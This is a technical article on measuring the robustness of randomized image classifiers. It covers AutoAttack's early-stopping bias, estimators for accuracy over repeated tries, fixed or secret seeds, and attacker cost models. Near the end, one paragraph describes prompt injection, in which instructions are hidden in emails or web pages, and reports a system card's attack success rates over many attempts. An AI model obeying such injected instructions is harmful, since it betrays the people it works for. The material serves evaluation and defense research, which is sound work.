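As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020), AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images on which the earlier attacks failed. This saves computation without changing the score of a deterministic classifier, but it can bias a random classifier's score in either direction.

An attack that stops at the first wrong answer looks too strong if that answer is recorded as the final result, and too weak if the saved image is classified again, because the search ended early. Suppose a full search of 100 steps would raise q, the chance that an image is misclassified on one draw, to 0.9, but q stays at 0.05 for the first 20 steps. A search that checks the label after every step will stop within those 20 steps 64% of the time. The image it returns then gets the right label 95% of the time, whereas a full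 search would have cut that to 10%.

The published results for DiffAttack appear to overstate its strength. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) defines a successful attack as an image that the classifier mislabels after purification. Its formula treats purification as a function with a single output, so it doesn't specify how many of the possible random outputs the classifier must get wrong. The paper reports a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure, but Du and colleagues measured 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50 on saved DiffAttack images. They warn that reporting success from the first wrong answer can overstate an attack. They also plot the attack's loss for one example image. The loss was much lower at the first wrong answer than after it settled at about step 20.

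Only the 55.49% is comparable with the published figure, because both describe a system that answers from a single draw. Even this 8.6-point difference is weak evidence by itself. The published accuracies, 87.50% on clean images and 46.88% under attack, equal 56 and 30 images out of 64, which suggests a very small test set. With 64 images, the standard error is about 6 points. A second purifier's score also rose, from a published 54.69% to 64.70%, when Du and colleagues re-scored it with one draw. Both increases are in the direction expected from early stopping.

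AutoAttack's version for random classifiers had the opposite problem, because it accepted a candidate image after a single wrong answer. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* fixes this by keeping the candidate with the lowest accuracy over 20 answers. The attack uses these answers to choose an image, and one wrong answer among them does not make the image count as lost. The table gives the accuracy of three purifiers on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The DDPM purifier adds fresh noise at every denoising step, while the DDIM purifier adds noise only at the start.

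| Purifier | Original AutoAttack | Repaired AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% |
| DDPM | 57.81% | 46.88% |
| DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% |

At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the repair lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 6.5 points. On DiffPure, the repaired suite came within 0.3 points of an ordinary PGD attack with EOT, which scored 55.96%. The repaired suite took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM purifier, about five times as long as PGD.

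Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% for DiffPure, 14 points below the unrepaired 62.11%, but the repair removes 6 points of that gap. A longer PGD attack in the same paper, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, reached 48.93%. Better gradients therefore explain much less than the full 14 points.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* gives a more extreme example. It combined EOT with the standard version of AutoAttack, which is designed for deterministic classifiers. On photographs in ten classes, the random transformation defense had 89.04% accuracy without an attack, 85.46% under this combination, and 70.79% under the basic EOT attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.13% under the combination and 33.83% under the basic EOT attack. AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks, so it should not do worse than one simple attack. A likely reason it did is that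 it stops at the first wrong answer.

### Why RobustBench excludes random classifiers

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers with a "fully deterministic forward pass", so the same input always gives the same output. They give three reasons. EOT is often effective against random classifiers but not always sufficient. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, which weakens standard attacks even when the defense is not robust. And because the label can change between runs, "even the definition of robust accuracy differs" from the one for deterministic networks. They accept that randomness can be useful and promise to lift the restriction if a reliable standard test becomes available.

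The policy protects the leaderboard, but it doesn't stop people from running AutoAttack on random classifiers. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, did so before they knew AutoAttack could fail on them. When AutoAttack detects a random classifier, it prints a warning that they call easy to miss and suggests its random version. That version runs only gradient attacks with EOT, using 20 draws per step and one restart. It omits Square, the one attack in the standard suite that works without gradients. A classifier can also be random by accident. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and stays on if an engineer forgets to take the network out of training mode.

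The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured for each defense. This is the right figure for a deterministic classifier, because every attack gives a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy and the lowest bound is the tightest. But if the classifier is random, the lowest of many noisy scores would tend to fall below the true accuracy, even if every attack were equally strong.

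### Choosing the worst image

A tester faces the same problem with a single image. A long attack produces many candidate perturbations, and the tester wants the one with the highest q. Suppose an attack produces 100 candidates that all have a q of 0.3, and the tester collects ten answers for each. The candidate with the most wrong answers will have about 6.8 on average. Because of this effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, a tester who reports those ten answers will record about 32% accuracy on average for an image that the classifier gets right 70% of the time.

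The solution is to choose the image with one set of draws and score it with another. On the fresh draws, the classifier will be right about the chosen candidate 70% of the time on average, which is its true accuracy on that image. Because the choice is noisy, the tester may still pick a candidate whose q is a little lower than the best one's. This makes the attack slightly weaker, so the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, apart from sampling error.

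This matters for the repaired AutoAttack. If it chooses among three candidates that all have a q of 0.3, the one that looks worst after 20 answers will appear to have a q of about 0.39. The appendix describing the repair does not specify whether the final accuracy comes from those 20 answers or from new ones. If it comes from the same 20, part of the 6-to-11-point drop is an artifact, though the close agreement with PGD on DiffPure suggests that this part is small.

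Wang and colleagues score the image at every step of the attack, using the ten draws that they then use to calculate the next gradient. They argue that no information leaks from the attack into the score, because the classifier has not seen these draws when the tester scores the image. That is true for each step, but not for the lowest score over up to 150 steps, which is what their algorithm returns. If the code takes this minimum over the score of the whole test set, the effect is probably a few points at most. If it takes the minimum for each image separately, the effect could be large. An image with a constant q of 0.001 survives ten tries 99% of the time, but ten tries at each of 150 steps only 22% of the time.

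Du and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring saved images with new draws. They also tested whether it matters which image the attack saves. At 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy on one fresh draw was 43.53% when PGD saved its last image and 45.69% when a related attack with adaptive step sizes saved the image with the highest loss. With 50 draws, the two scores were 41.76% and 42.75%.

### Estimating accuracy over k tries

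Suppose a tester collects N answers for an image and finds s wrong ones. The simplest way to estimate the chance of getting no wrong answers in k tries is to put the observed error rate into the formula, which gives (1 − s/N)^k. With one wrong answer in ten, the estimate for five tries is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

This plug-in estimate is too high on average, by Jensen's inequality. The table shows the average estimate of survival over ten tries for an image with q = 0.1, whose true chance of surviving is 0.35.

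| Answers per image | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

Adding images does not remove this bias. An unbiased estimate comes from counting. The tester asks what share of the possible groups of k answers, chosen from the N that the tester collected, contains no wrong answer:

estimate = C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

With N = 10, s = 1 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five answers, and 126 of them leave out the one wrong answer, so the estimate is 0.50. The difference from 0.59 is large for a single image and doesn't average out over a test set.

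Wang and colleagues proved that this estimate has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. An unbiased estimate requires N to be at least k. Whatever number a tester assigns to each possible value of s, the average result is a polynomial in q of degree at most N. The target, (1 − q)^k, has degree k, so the two can't agree for every q if N is less than k.

When N equals k, the estimate is 1 if all the answers are right and 0 otherwise, which is how Wang and colleagues score their ten answers per image. Collecting more than k answers makes the result less dependent on luck. For example, an image with one wrong answer in 20 scores 0.5 for ten tries, but a tester who saw only ten of those answers would record 0 or 1, depending on which ten.

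Wang and colleagues also tested the plug-in estimate on three purifiers. In their example, a laboratory door with face recognition gives each visitor up to five attempts, so k is 5. They varied N from 1 to 10. With one answer per image, the estimate greatly understated the risk, and with two it varied widely. It became stable and accurate once N reached 5, and they recommend an N of at least k.

### What a run of right answers proves

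An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise for one image. With one wrong answer in ten, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the chance of surviving five tries could be between 5% and 99%. The unbiased estimate of that chance, 0.50, is useful only as one term in an average over many images.

Even if a classifier labels an image correctly on all 300 draws, an attacker with 100 tries may still have a better than even chance of fooling it. If q, the chance of a wrong answer on each draw, were 1%, the tester would still see 300 right answers in a row about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore rule out values of q above 1% with 95% confidence, but not values just below it. At a q of 1%, an attacker who gets 100 tries succeeds 63% of the time.

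In general, after N right answers and no wrong ones, the upper 95% confidence bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N. To show with 95% confidence that an image will survive k tries at least 90% of the time, a tester needs about 28 right answers for each try, with no wrong ones among them:

| Tries the attacker gets | Right answers needed, with none wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 285 |
| 100 | 2,844 |

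Using this many draws is practical for a few tries. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step runs the purifier 2,000 times and calculates a gradient each time, so 285 scoring draws add about 14% to the number of runs. Scoring 100 tries takes more runs than the attack. If the system combines 50 draws into each answer, all of these run counts are 50 times higher.

Du and colleagues recommend 50 draws per answer to make each answer stable. They purified each attacked image ten times with 1, 20, 50 or 100 draws per answer, and tested whether the logit of the true label was clearly separated from the highest wrong one. The share of images with a clear separation rose with the number of draws, and they chose 50 as a compromise between separation and computation. A tester who takes one such answer per image still has an N of 1 and can't estimate accuracy over repeated tries.

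### More images or more draws?

A score for a test set is uncertain for two reasons. Another set of images might be easier or harder, and another set of draws might be luckier. For expected accuracy, measured on M images with N answers each, the two sources add up as follows:

(standard error)² = [variance of q across images + (average of q(1 − q)) / N] / M

More answers per image shrink only the second term, while more images shrink both. Classifier A, which always fails on the same 10% of images, has only the first term, and classifier B has only the second. With 1,000 images and one answer each, both have a standard error of about 0.9 points. With 100 answers per image, A's standard error stays the same and B's falls to 0.09.

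Wang and colleagues' measurements of DiffPure lie in between. If the 46% of images with mixed answers all had the same q, the standard error of expected accuracy over 512 images would be 2.2 points with one answer per image, 1.7 with ten and 1.6 with an unlimited number. Any variation in q among the mixed images would make extra answers even less useful. Once each image has about ten answers, a tester who wants a more precise average should therefore add images instead of answers.

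Published error bars often reflect the randomness of the draws but not the choice of images. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reports 95% intervals from ten independent runs, such as 6.34% ± 0.35 under its own attack. Repeating a test on the same images doesn't measure the effect of choosing those images. In the three trials that Du and colleagues ran on the same 60 images, the standard deviation was 5.4 points with one draw and 1.7 points with 50. But at an accuracy of about 57%, a different random set of 60 images would typically move the score by about 6 points, however many draws the tester used. Using a fixed subset of images makes comparisons within a study fairer but doesn't remove this uncertainty.

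The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per image and then the standard error of those scores across the images. This covers both sources of error, because each image's score includes the randomness of its draws. Boytsov and colleagues do something similar for their samples of 500 CIFAR images and 200 ImageNet images. They report, for example, 90.8% ± 2.5 for a system that picks one of three adversarially trained networks at random, each behind a small extra network that makes gradients misleading. They label the margin as 99%, but with 500 images it is closer to a 95% margin, and the 99% margin would be about 3.3 points.

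Neither margin accounts for the error from a weak attack. The 90.8% came from AutoAttack's gradient attacks followed by Square. When Boytsov and colleagues instead generated the perturbations on the networks without the extra layers in front, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

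## Does fixing the random seed stop repeated tries?

Submitting the same image again helps an attacker only if the system draws new random numbers for each try. Lucas and colleagues propose resetting the seed before every prediction, so that an image always gets the same answer. But an attacker can still change the image between tries, and one who learns the seed can build images to defeat the exact noise it produces.

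### What a fixed seed changes

With the seed fixed, q is either 0 or 1 for every image, so expected, majority-vote and any-of-k accuracy are all equal. This score applies only to the seed the tester used, and another seed could give a different score.

A fixed seed also makes testing easier. Lucas and colleagues choose up to six directions in the space of images, divide each into small steps and classify every point on the resulting grid. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts succeeded on every image where any of their search methods did. On a deterministic defense with misleading gradients, the same attack succeeded on 86% of such images and the grid on 95%, which exposed the problem with the gradients. The grid is harder to use on a random classifier, because a wrong label at one point may be due to chance.

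### Three defenses with a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues built fixed-seed versions of three random defenses and attacked both the original and fixed-seed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10 images. These experiments test whether the attacker's search gets easier when the noise stops changing, and they do not involve repeated tries.

Randomized smoothing reached the same robust accuracy with a fixed seed as with random noise once each answer combined predictions on about five noisy copies of the image, far fewer than the usual 100. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining several predictions near the image, not from the randomness of the noise.

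The second defense adds noise to the image once and then uses an energy-based model to make the image look more natural. Lucas and colleagues tested it with one, two and five noisy copies per answer, at four perturbation sizes. The random and fixed versions were almost equally robust in every case.

DiffPure gave a different result. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues also tried cycling through a few patterns, using the next one for each prediction. Two patterns gave 83%, and three gave the same accuracy as fresh noise. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, since the version with one fixed pattern keeps 76% of the random version's score.

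The 88% is too high to support that conclusion. Other groups measured 89% for DiffPure on clean images, so the attack probably had almost no effect on the random version. Later attacks lowered DiffPure's expected accuracy to between 45% and 49%. The experiment still shows that fixing the noise helped the attacker by 21 points.

The 83% for two patterns also holds only for a single try. If the system alternates between two patterns that the attacker knows, the attacker can build an image to defeat one of them and submit it twice in a row. The system must use that pattern on one of the two submissions. Accuracy over two tries therefore cannot exceed accuracy with that pattern alone, which was 67% in this experiment. This limit is deduced from the design, since Lucas and colleagues did not run the attack.

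### An attacker who knows the noise

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tests a defense against an attacker who knows the random numbers as well as the network. The defense purifies images with a DDPM, which adds noise at the start and again at every denoising step. The attacker takes 20 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images.

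| Noise that the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the attacker averages ten draws per step) | 47.27% |
| Starting noise only | 45.41% |
| Denoising noise only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The purifier keeps much of its accuracy if either source of noise stays secret, but it loses almost two thirds of it when the attacker knows both. The DDIM purifier adds noise only at the start, so an attacker who knows the starting noise knows all of its noise. *PurSAMERE* reports that the DDIM purifier's accuracy then falls from 42.19% to 4.98%. Without a purifier, the classifier scores 0%.

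Liu and Wei ran a similar test independently. On CIFAR-10, their purifier scored 59.3% against EOT with fresh noise and 23.7% when the attack and the evaluation used the same fixed noise. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 29.5%.

They also explain why some robustness remains. When they purified many slightly different versions of an image with the same noise, the outputs were about four times closer together than the inputs, so purification shrinks the attacker's perturbation. With fresh noise each time, the outputs were about three times further apart than the inputs. Adding more noise before denoising shrinks the perturbation further, and the fixed-noise score rose from 0.1% with 10 noise steps to 35.3% with 150.

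The two papers disagree about the points that disappear when the attacker knows the noise. Liu and Wei treat the fixed-noise score as the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to attacks that fail to find good perturbations. The other paper argues that the randomness gives real protection. Its evidence is a one-step attack on 128 images that averaged the gradients from 128 known noise patterns. This raised the classifier's loss much less than an attack built for a single known pattern did. The result suggests that no single perturbation works well against all the patterns, although a one-step attack is weak evidence.

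Both scores can help bound the expected accuracy of a system that draws fresh noise. If the known-noise attack is close to the best possible, its score is a lower limit, because an attacker who can build a different perturbation for each noise pattern does at least as well, on average, as one who must use the same perturbation against all of them. The score under EOT is an upper limit. For the DDPM purifier, the lower limit is 16.80% and the upper limit, from a longer EOT attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, is 41.02%. Neither limit applies to an attacker with repeated tries.

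The known-noise score doesn't have to be low. The PurSAMERE purifier moves each image to a nearby point that is typical under its diffusion model. It uses fixed seeds, which the paper assumes the attacker knows. On 1,000 images, it scored 69.08% against a 20-step attack and 67.9% against a 200-step attack. Both attacks used approximate gradients from BPDA. The paper compares these scores with the 16.80% and 4.98% above as if the attacks were the same, but those two purifiers faced exact gradients. An exact-gradient attack might lower PurSAMERE's scores considerably.

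### Why the results point in different directions

Lucas and colleagues conclude that fixing the seed costs little robustness, while the known-noise tests found large losses. For diffusion purification, however, all the experiments found a loss:

| Test | Fresh noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, DiffPure | 88% | 67% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, DDPM | 47.27% | 16.80% |
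| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| Liu and Wei, ImageNet | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Much of the difference between the scores comes from the strength of the attacks. Lucas and colleagues used the published code for each defense, which for DiffPure probably meant the inaccurate adjoint gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first attacking a random defense with its randomness fixed, and restoring the randomness gradually only after that attack succeeds. If the attack fails even with the randomness fixed, it probably doesn't work properly. By that standard, a score of 67% with a single noise pattern was a sign that the attack needed repair.

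The number of draws behind each answer also matters. A smoothed classifier that combines many noisy copies gives nearly the same answer whichever noise it uses, so knowing the noise helps the attacker little. DiffPure uses one draw per answer, and its output varies widely with the noise. This explains why fixing the seed made no measurable difference to smoothing but lowered DiffPure's score. It doesn't explain why fixing the seed had almost no effect on the energy-based defense, even with a single noisy copy. Either the noise matters little in that defense or the attack was too weak to exploit it, and the experiment can't show which.

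The studies also differ in how fully the attacker could optimize against the noise. In the known-noise tests, every random number was the same during the attack and the evaluation. Lucas and colleagues say the starting noise is DiffPure's only random component and report fixing it. If the denoising noise still varied, their attacker knew only part of the noise, which the table for the DDPM purifier shows is much less helpful. If resetting the seed also fixed the denoising noise, the gap must come from the weak attack. Lucas and colleagues leave the effect of an attacker knowing the seed to future work.

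A public fixed seed may be no better than fresh noise against an attacker with ten tries. For DiffPure with fresh noise, Wang and colleagues measured an any-of-10 accuracy of 22.66%, and Kassis and colleagues 17.19%. The known-noise score of 16.80% is about the same, although the classifiers, purifiers and attacks differed. The fixed seed has a clearer advantage on clean images. Liu and Wei's fixed-noise purifier labels 85.8% of them correctly no matter how often someone submits them, while ten tries lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 91% to 77% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

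### What the operator gives up

With a fixed seed, a classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same input, so its mistakes become permanent. Suppose 10,000 people upload the same banned picture to a filter that misses it with probability q = 0.001. With fresh randomness, about ten copies get through. With a fixed seed, there is a 99.9% chance that none do and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 do. Honest users also can't correct a mistake by trying again. If q is 0.05 for someone's photograph, a random system that gets it wrong will probably get it right on the next try, but a fixed-seed system will keep getting it wrong.

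The operator can end these permanent failures by changing the seed periodically, but each change gives the attacker a new draw on the same image. If the seed changes daily and q is 0.01, an attacker who submits the same image every day for a year has a 97% chance of at least one success.

Randomized smoothing can also lose its guarantee if the attacker knows the noise. Its proof limits the chance that newly drawn noise produces a wrong answer on an image the attacker has already chosen. An attacker who knows the noise can instead search on a private copy of the classifier for a nearby image that it misclassifies with that noise. The proof doesn't limit how often such a search succeeds. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this loss, but found that knowing the noise didn't help an attacker in practice once the vote included at least five noisy copies of the image. Their test used one kind of attack,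 so it doesn't replace the proof.

Keeping the seed secret does not protect the guarantee if the random number generator is flawed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, changed one bit in every 64 that a generator produced. This made the certified robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the change. The attack requires control over the operator's software, which an ordinary user does not have.

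Fixing the seed also helps an attacker who sees only labels, because random answers no longer mislead the search for the boundary between two labels. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows how randomness can block this search, using a deliberately trivial defense that adds a little noise to each image. The noise stopped a label-only attack because it kept shifting the boundary slightly. With a fixed seed the boundary stays still and every answer is reliable, so label-only attacks should work better. Lucas and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it.

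### Secret seeds, keyed seeds and stored answers

An operator who wants consistent answers can keep one seed secret, compute a seed from each image with a secret key, or store each answer and return it when the same image arrives again. The table compares these schemes with fresh randomness, based on how the schemes work rather than on an experiment.

| Scheme | Same image submitted again | One pixel value changed | If the secret leaks |
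|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness | New draw | New draw | There is no secret |
| One secret seed | Same answer | Same noise, usually the same answer | The attacker can optimize against the noise used for every image |
| Seed from image and key | Same answer | New draw | The attacker can work out the noise for any image in advance |
| Stored answers | Same answer while the record lasts | New draw | There is no secret |

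*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) describes a defense that transforms each image by fitting a small neural network to it. A single secret 64-bit seed determines the network's starting values and the order in which it processes the pixels. The paper assumes that the attacker knows everything except this seed.

Liu and Wei made the closest measurement for diffusion purification by building perturbations for one noise pattern and testing them on another. The purifier kept 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.8% on clean images and 23.7% when the attacker had the right pattern. A secret seed therefore helps against an attacker who guesses a single pattern. An attacker who averages over many patterns does better. On the first submission, a secret seed gives about the same protection as fresh noise, because the attacker doesn't know the noise pattern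 in either case.

Fixing the seed makes a difference on later tries. When Liu and Wei changed an image slightly but kept the noise, the purifier moved the image in almost the same direction, with a correlation of 0.93. With the same image and different noise, the correlation was only 0.22. Small changes to the image should therefore rarely change the answer under a secret fixed seed, so the attacker needs substantially different perturbations. They can easily produce these on a private copy of the system by building each one for a different noise pattern, since such perturbations have a correlation of only 0.08 with each other. Suppose ten such perturbations each have a 10% chance of fooling the system. If the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. In practice, an image that resists one perturbation is probably more likely to resist the others, so the true figure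 would be lower.

The seed must also be hard to guess. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that machine learning software often sets the seed from a fixed string or the system time. If the operator used the time in seconds and the attacker knows the day, the seed has 86,400 possible values. The attacker can submit images that the system misclassifies under about half of all seeds, run each candidate seed on a private copy, and discard those whose answers differ from the system's. Each image removes about half of the candidates, so about 17 images would leave one or two. The search takes about 173,000 purifications, roughly as many as an attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs for 86 images. A random 64-bit seed makes this search impractical.

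*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) requires a secret to be easy to replace and impossible to extract. But to replace the paper's own key, the operator has to retrain the model. A seed for smoothing or purification is easier to replace, because the network already works with any noise pattern.

The system can **compute the seed from the image and a secret key**, so that identical images get identical noise without any stored record. Different images get different noise, so one unlucky seed can't spoil the answers for a whole test set. But changing a single pixel value by 1, which no one would notice, gives a new seed. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so an attacker can make up to 6,144 copies that each differ from it by 1 in one number. These copies have nearly the same chance q of being misclassified. If q is 0.01, an attacker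 who submits 100 of them succeeds 63% of the time, the same as with 100 tries against fresh randomness.

Without the key, an attacker can compute the seed for every copy and test them all privately. If q is 0.01, about 61 of the 6,144 copies would get a wrong answer, and the attacker could submit one of those and succeed on the first try.

The operator could round the pixel values before computing the seed so that most tiny changes don't affect it, but this helps only a little. If the system rounds each value down to a multiple of 16, about one value in eight is next to a rounding boundary, so the attacker can still get a new seed by changing any one of about 384 values by 1.

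The operator can instead keep fresh randomness and store the answer to each image. This needs no secret and preserves the smoothing guarantee for each new image, but an attacker can still get a new draw by changing one pixel or waiting for a record to expire. The operator also needs storage that all the servers share. Kassis and colleagues list spam and phishing filters among the services that keep no state between submissions, so these services would have to start keeping records.

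A system could also return the stored answer for any image that closely resembles an earlier one. This would block the 6,144 copies, but an attacker who got one wrong answer could then get the same wrong answer for every similar image.

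## Which rule fits a deployed system that can be queried repeatedly?

Fixing the random seed or storing past answers does not stop an attacker who changes the image slightly before each try. The number of tries to expect and the choice of scoring rule both depend on what the attacker loses on a failed try, how many tries the system allows and what one success is worth.

### When does another try pay?

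Let V be the value of one success to the attacker and c the cost of one try. A try pays on average when

q × V > c

Suppose a success is worth $10 and a try costs one cent. The attacker then profits on average from any image where q, the chance that one try succeeds, is above 0.001. If q is 0.02, each try earns an average of 20 cents before its cost. The chance of at least one success passes one half at 35 tries, which cost 35 cents.

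When the system draws fresh randomness for each try, a failure leaves q unchanged, so if the first try pays, the next one does too. An attacker who stops at the first success and may try up to k times makes an average profit of

(qV − c) × (1 − (1 − q)^k) / q

The last part of the formula, (1 − (1 − q)^k) / q, is the average number of tries. In the example, the profit is 19 cents with one try allowed, $1.74 with ten and $9.50 with no limit. Limiting the number of tries lowers the profit but doesn't change which images are worth attacking.

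A failed try can also bring a penalty. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model attack and defense as a game in which each side acts only if it pays. If F is the penalty for a failure, an attack pays when

q > (c + F) / (V + F)

With a penalty of $1, the threshold in the example rises from 0.001 to 0.09. At a guarded entrance, failure can mean arrest. If entry is worth $10,000 to the attacker and arrest is as bad as losing $100,000, a single try is worthwhile only when q is above 0.91. A classifier with a q of 0.5 might deter attackers there but would be useless as a spam filter.

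Samsinger and colleagues expect the penalty to be negligible in practice, because most such attacks go unpunished. If the reward is also much larger than the cost of a try, the threshold is close to zero and a rational attacker always attacks.

However, the attacker may not know q. Someone with a private copy of the system can estimate it, but others learn about it only from their failures. Suppose an attacker thinks an image's q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, and a try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.005. After 55 failures, the attacker should put the chance that q is 0.02 at just under 25%, so another try is no longer worthwhile. If q is 0.02, the attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding within 55 tries.

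### Matching the rule to the threat

| Threat | Tries allowed | Value of a second success | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded entrance | One | None | Expected accuracy |
| Spam that earns money per delivered copy | Many | Same as the first | Expected accuracy |
| Login that locks after k failures | k | None | Any-of-k accuracy |
| Banned picture, or phishing aimed at one person | Unlimited | Little or none | Any-of-k accuracy for large k, or the share of images with a q below a threshold |

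**Expected accuracy** fits when the attacker has only one try, or when harm adds up with every wrong answer. If each copy of a spam message has probability q of getting through, a spammer who sends n copies gets about n × q of them delivered. If each delivery earns the same amount, only that total matters.

Samsinger and colleagues use a score of this kind. If a share ρ of all inputs is adversarial, a classifier's overall accuracy is

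(1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy

They apply it to a CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy falls from 95.2% to 87.3% with adversarial training. The undefended version has higher overall accuracy when fewer than about 17% of inputs are adversarial. They think the real share could be as low as 1%, in which case an operator may do better without the defense. But repeated queries raise this share. If one user in 100 is an attacker who submits an image 20 times, and everyone else submits one image once, about 17% of submissions are adversarial.

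The average over a test set also assumes that the attacker submits every image equally often. It understates the harm from Goodfellow's attacker, who keeps submitting the image with the highest q.

**Any-of-k accuracy** suits a login that locks after k failures, because an attacker needs only one success to open the account. As in any targeted attack, q covers only the label the attacker needs, which here is the one that opens the account. Wang and colleagues collect ten answers per image, which Kassis and colleagues interpret as a model of a system that blocks an attacker after about ten tries.

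The k in the score has to match the number of tries an attacker really gets. If q is 0.02, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once 18% of the time. If the ten-try limit resets every day, the attacker gets 300 tries in a month and succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time. The limit also applies to each account separately, so an attacker who makes ten tries at each of 1,000 accounts would get into about 183 of them.

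The operator can reduce the risk by lowering k. With three tries instead of ten, the attacker's chance at one account falls from 18% to 6%. A genuine user whom the system rejects 5% of the time would be locked out after three straight failures about once in 8,000 logins. A lock doesn't protect against success on the first try, which happens 2% of the time at this q.

**A large or unlimited k** suits filters that keep no record of earlier submissions. Kassis and colleagues therefore consider ten answers per image too lenient a test for spam, phishing and illegal-image filters. They are right when one success is enough, such as posting a banned picture or getting a phishing message to a particular employee. They are less clearly right about bulk spam, where expected accuracy still fits.

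A filter could keep records and look for runs of similar submissions. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, point out that an attacker can spread the submissions over a long period, which forces the operator to store and search a long history. The records make a failed try worse for the attacker only if the operator acts on them, for example by closing the account.

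Majority-vote accuracy suits a deployed system only if that system votes, and even then the attacker can retry. In the earlier two-class example with a p of 0.3, majority-vote accuracy gives the image a full score, but a vote over 11 draws is wrong 8% of the time, so an attacker with ten tries succeeds 56% of the time. With 101 draws, ten tries would succeed in about one in 10,000 attacks. The tester should therefore treat the voted answers like any other random predictions and apply the rule that fits the threat.

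### If tries are unlimited, does every random classifier fail?

A common objection to any-of-k accuracy is that it stops distinguishing defenses as k grows. Kassis and colleagues write that "any stochastic defense fails given enough queries". If q is above zero on every image, the score eventually falls to zero, whether q is one in ten or one in a million.

The answer is to report the whole curve of accuracy against k. Suppose system G has a q of 0.001 on every image, and system H has a q of 0.5 on 30% of images and 0 on the rest.

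| Tries | System G | System H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 70% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 70% |

G is the better system for up to 356 tries, and H is better beyond that. A score at ten tries would favor G by 29 points, while a score in the limit of unlimited tries would favor H by 70. Neither score would help an operator who expects a few hundred tries. The curves of real defenses cross too. In measurements by Wang and colleagues, DiffPure was slightly ahead of GDMP with one try and behind it with ten.

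The other format is the share of images with a q below a chosen threshold. The cost model sets the threshold at c/V, because an image with a lower q isn't worth attacking. If a person would spend an hour trying to upload a banned picture and each try takes a second, the threshold is roughly 1 in 3,600. At a threshold of 0.01, all of G's images pass and 70% of H's do. At 0.0005, none of G's pass and 70% of H's still do.

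The threshold gives a single number, but it gives opposite scores to images with q just above and just below it. The curve has no such jump, and readers can use it for different values of k. Both need many answers per image, at least k for each point on the curve and about 3,000 for a threshold of 0.001.

Some developers of language models already report how attack success changes with the number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that a model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 in one benchmark succeed 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. In a harder test, an attack program trained on 40 coding scenarios got 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke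 38 scenarios. An added safeguard that inspects incoming text cut the success rate per attempt to 12.80%, but the program still broke 36 scenarios. The safeguard therefore appears to help much more against a single attempt than against 200. The attempts were not copies of one fixed input, so 12.80% is not strictly a q. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive and notes that repeated attempts make a real attacker more likely to be detected. By contrast, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, according to VentureBeat.

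### Retries against a deterministic classifier

An attacker can also retry against a deterministic classifier by sending a different perturbation or a different image each time. Classifier A always fails on 10% of images, and classifier B fails on every image 10% of the time. If the attacker needs only one success, on any image, sending ten different images to A gives a 65% chance of success, the same as sending one image to B ten times. It would be unfair to compare them by allowing ten tries against B and only one against A.

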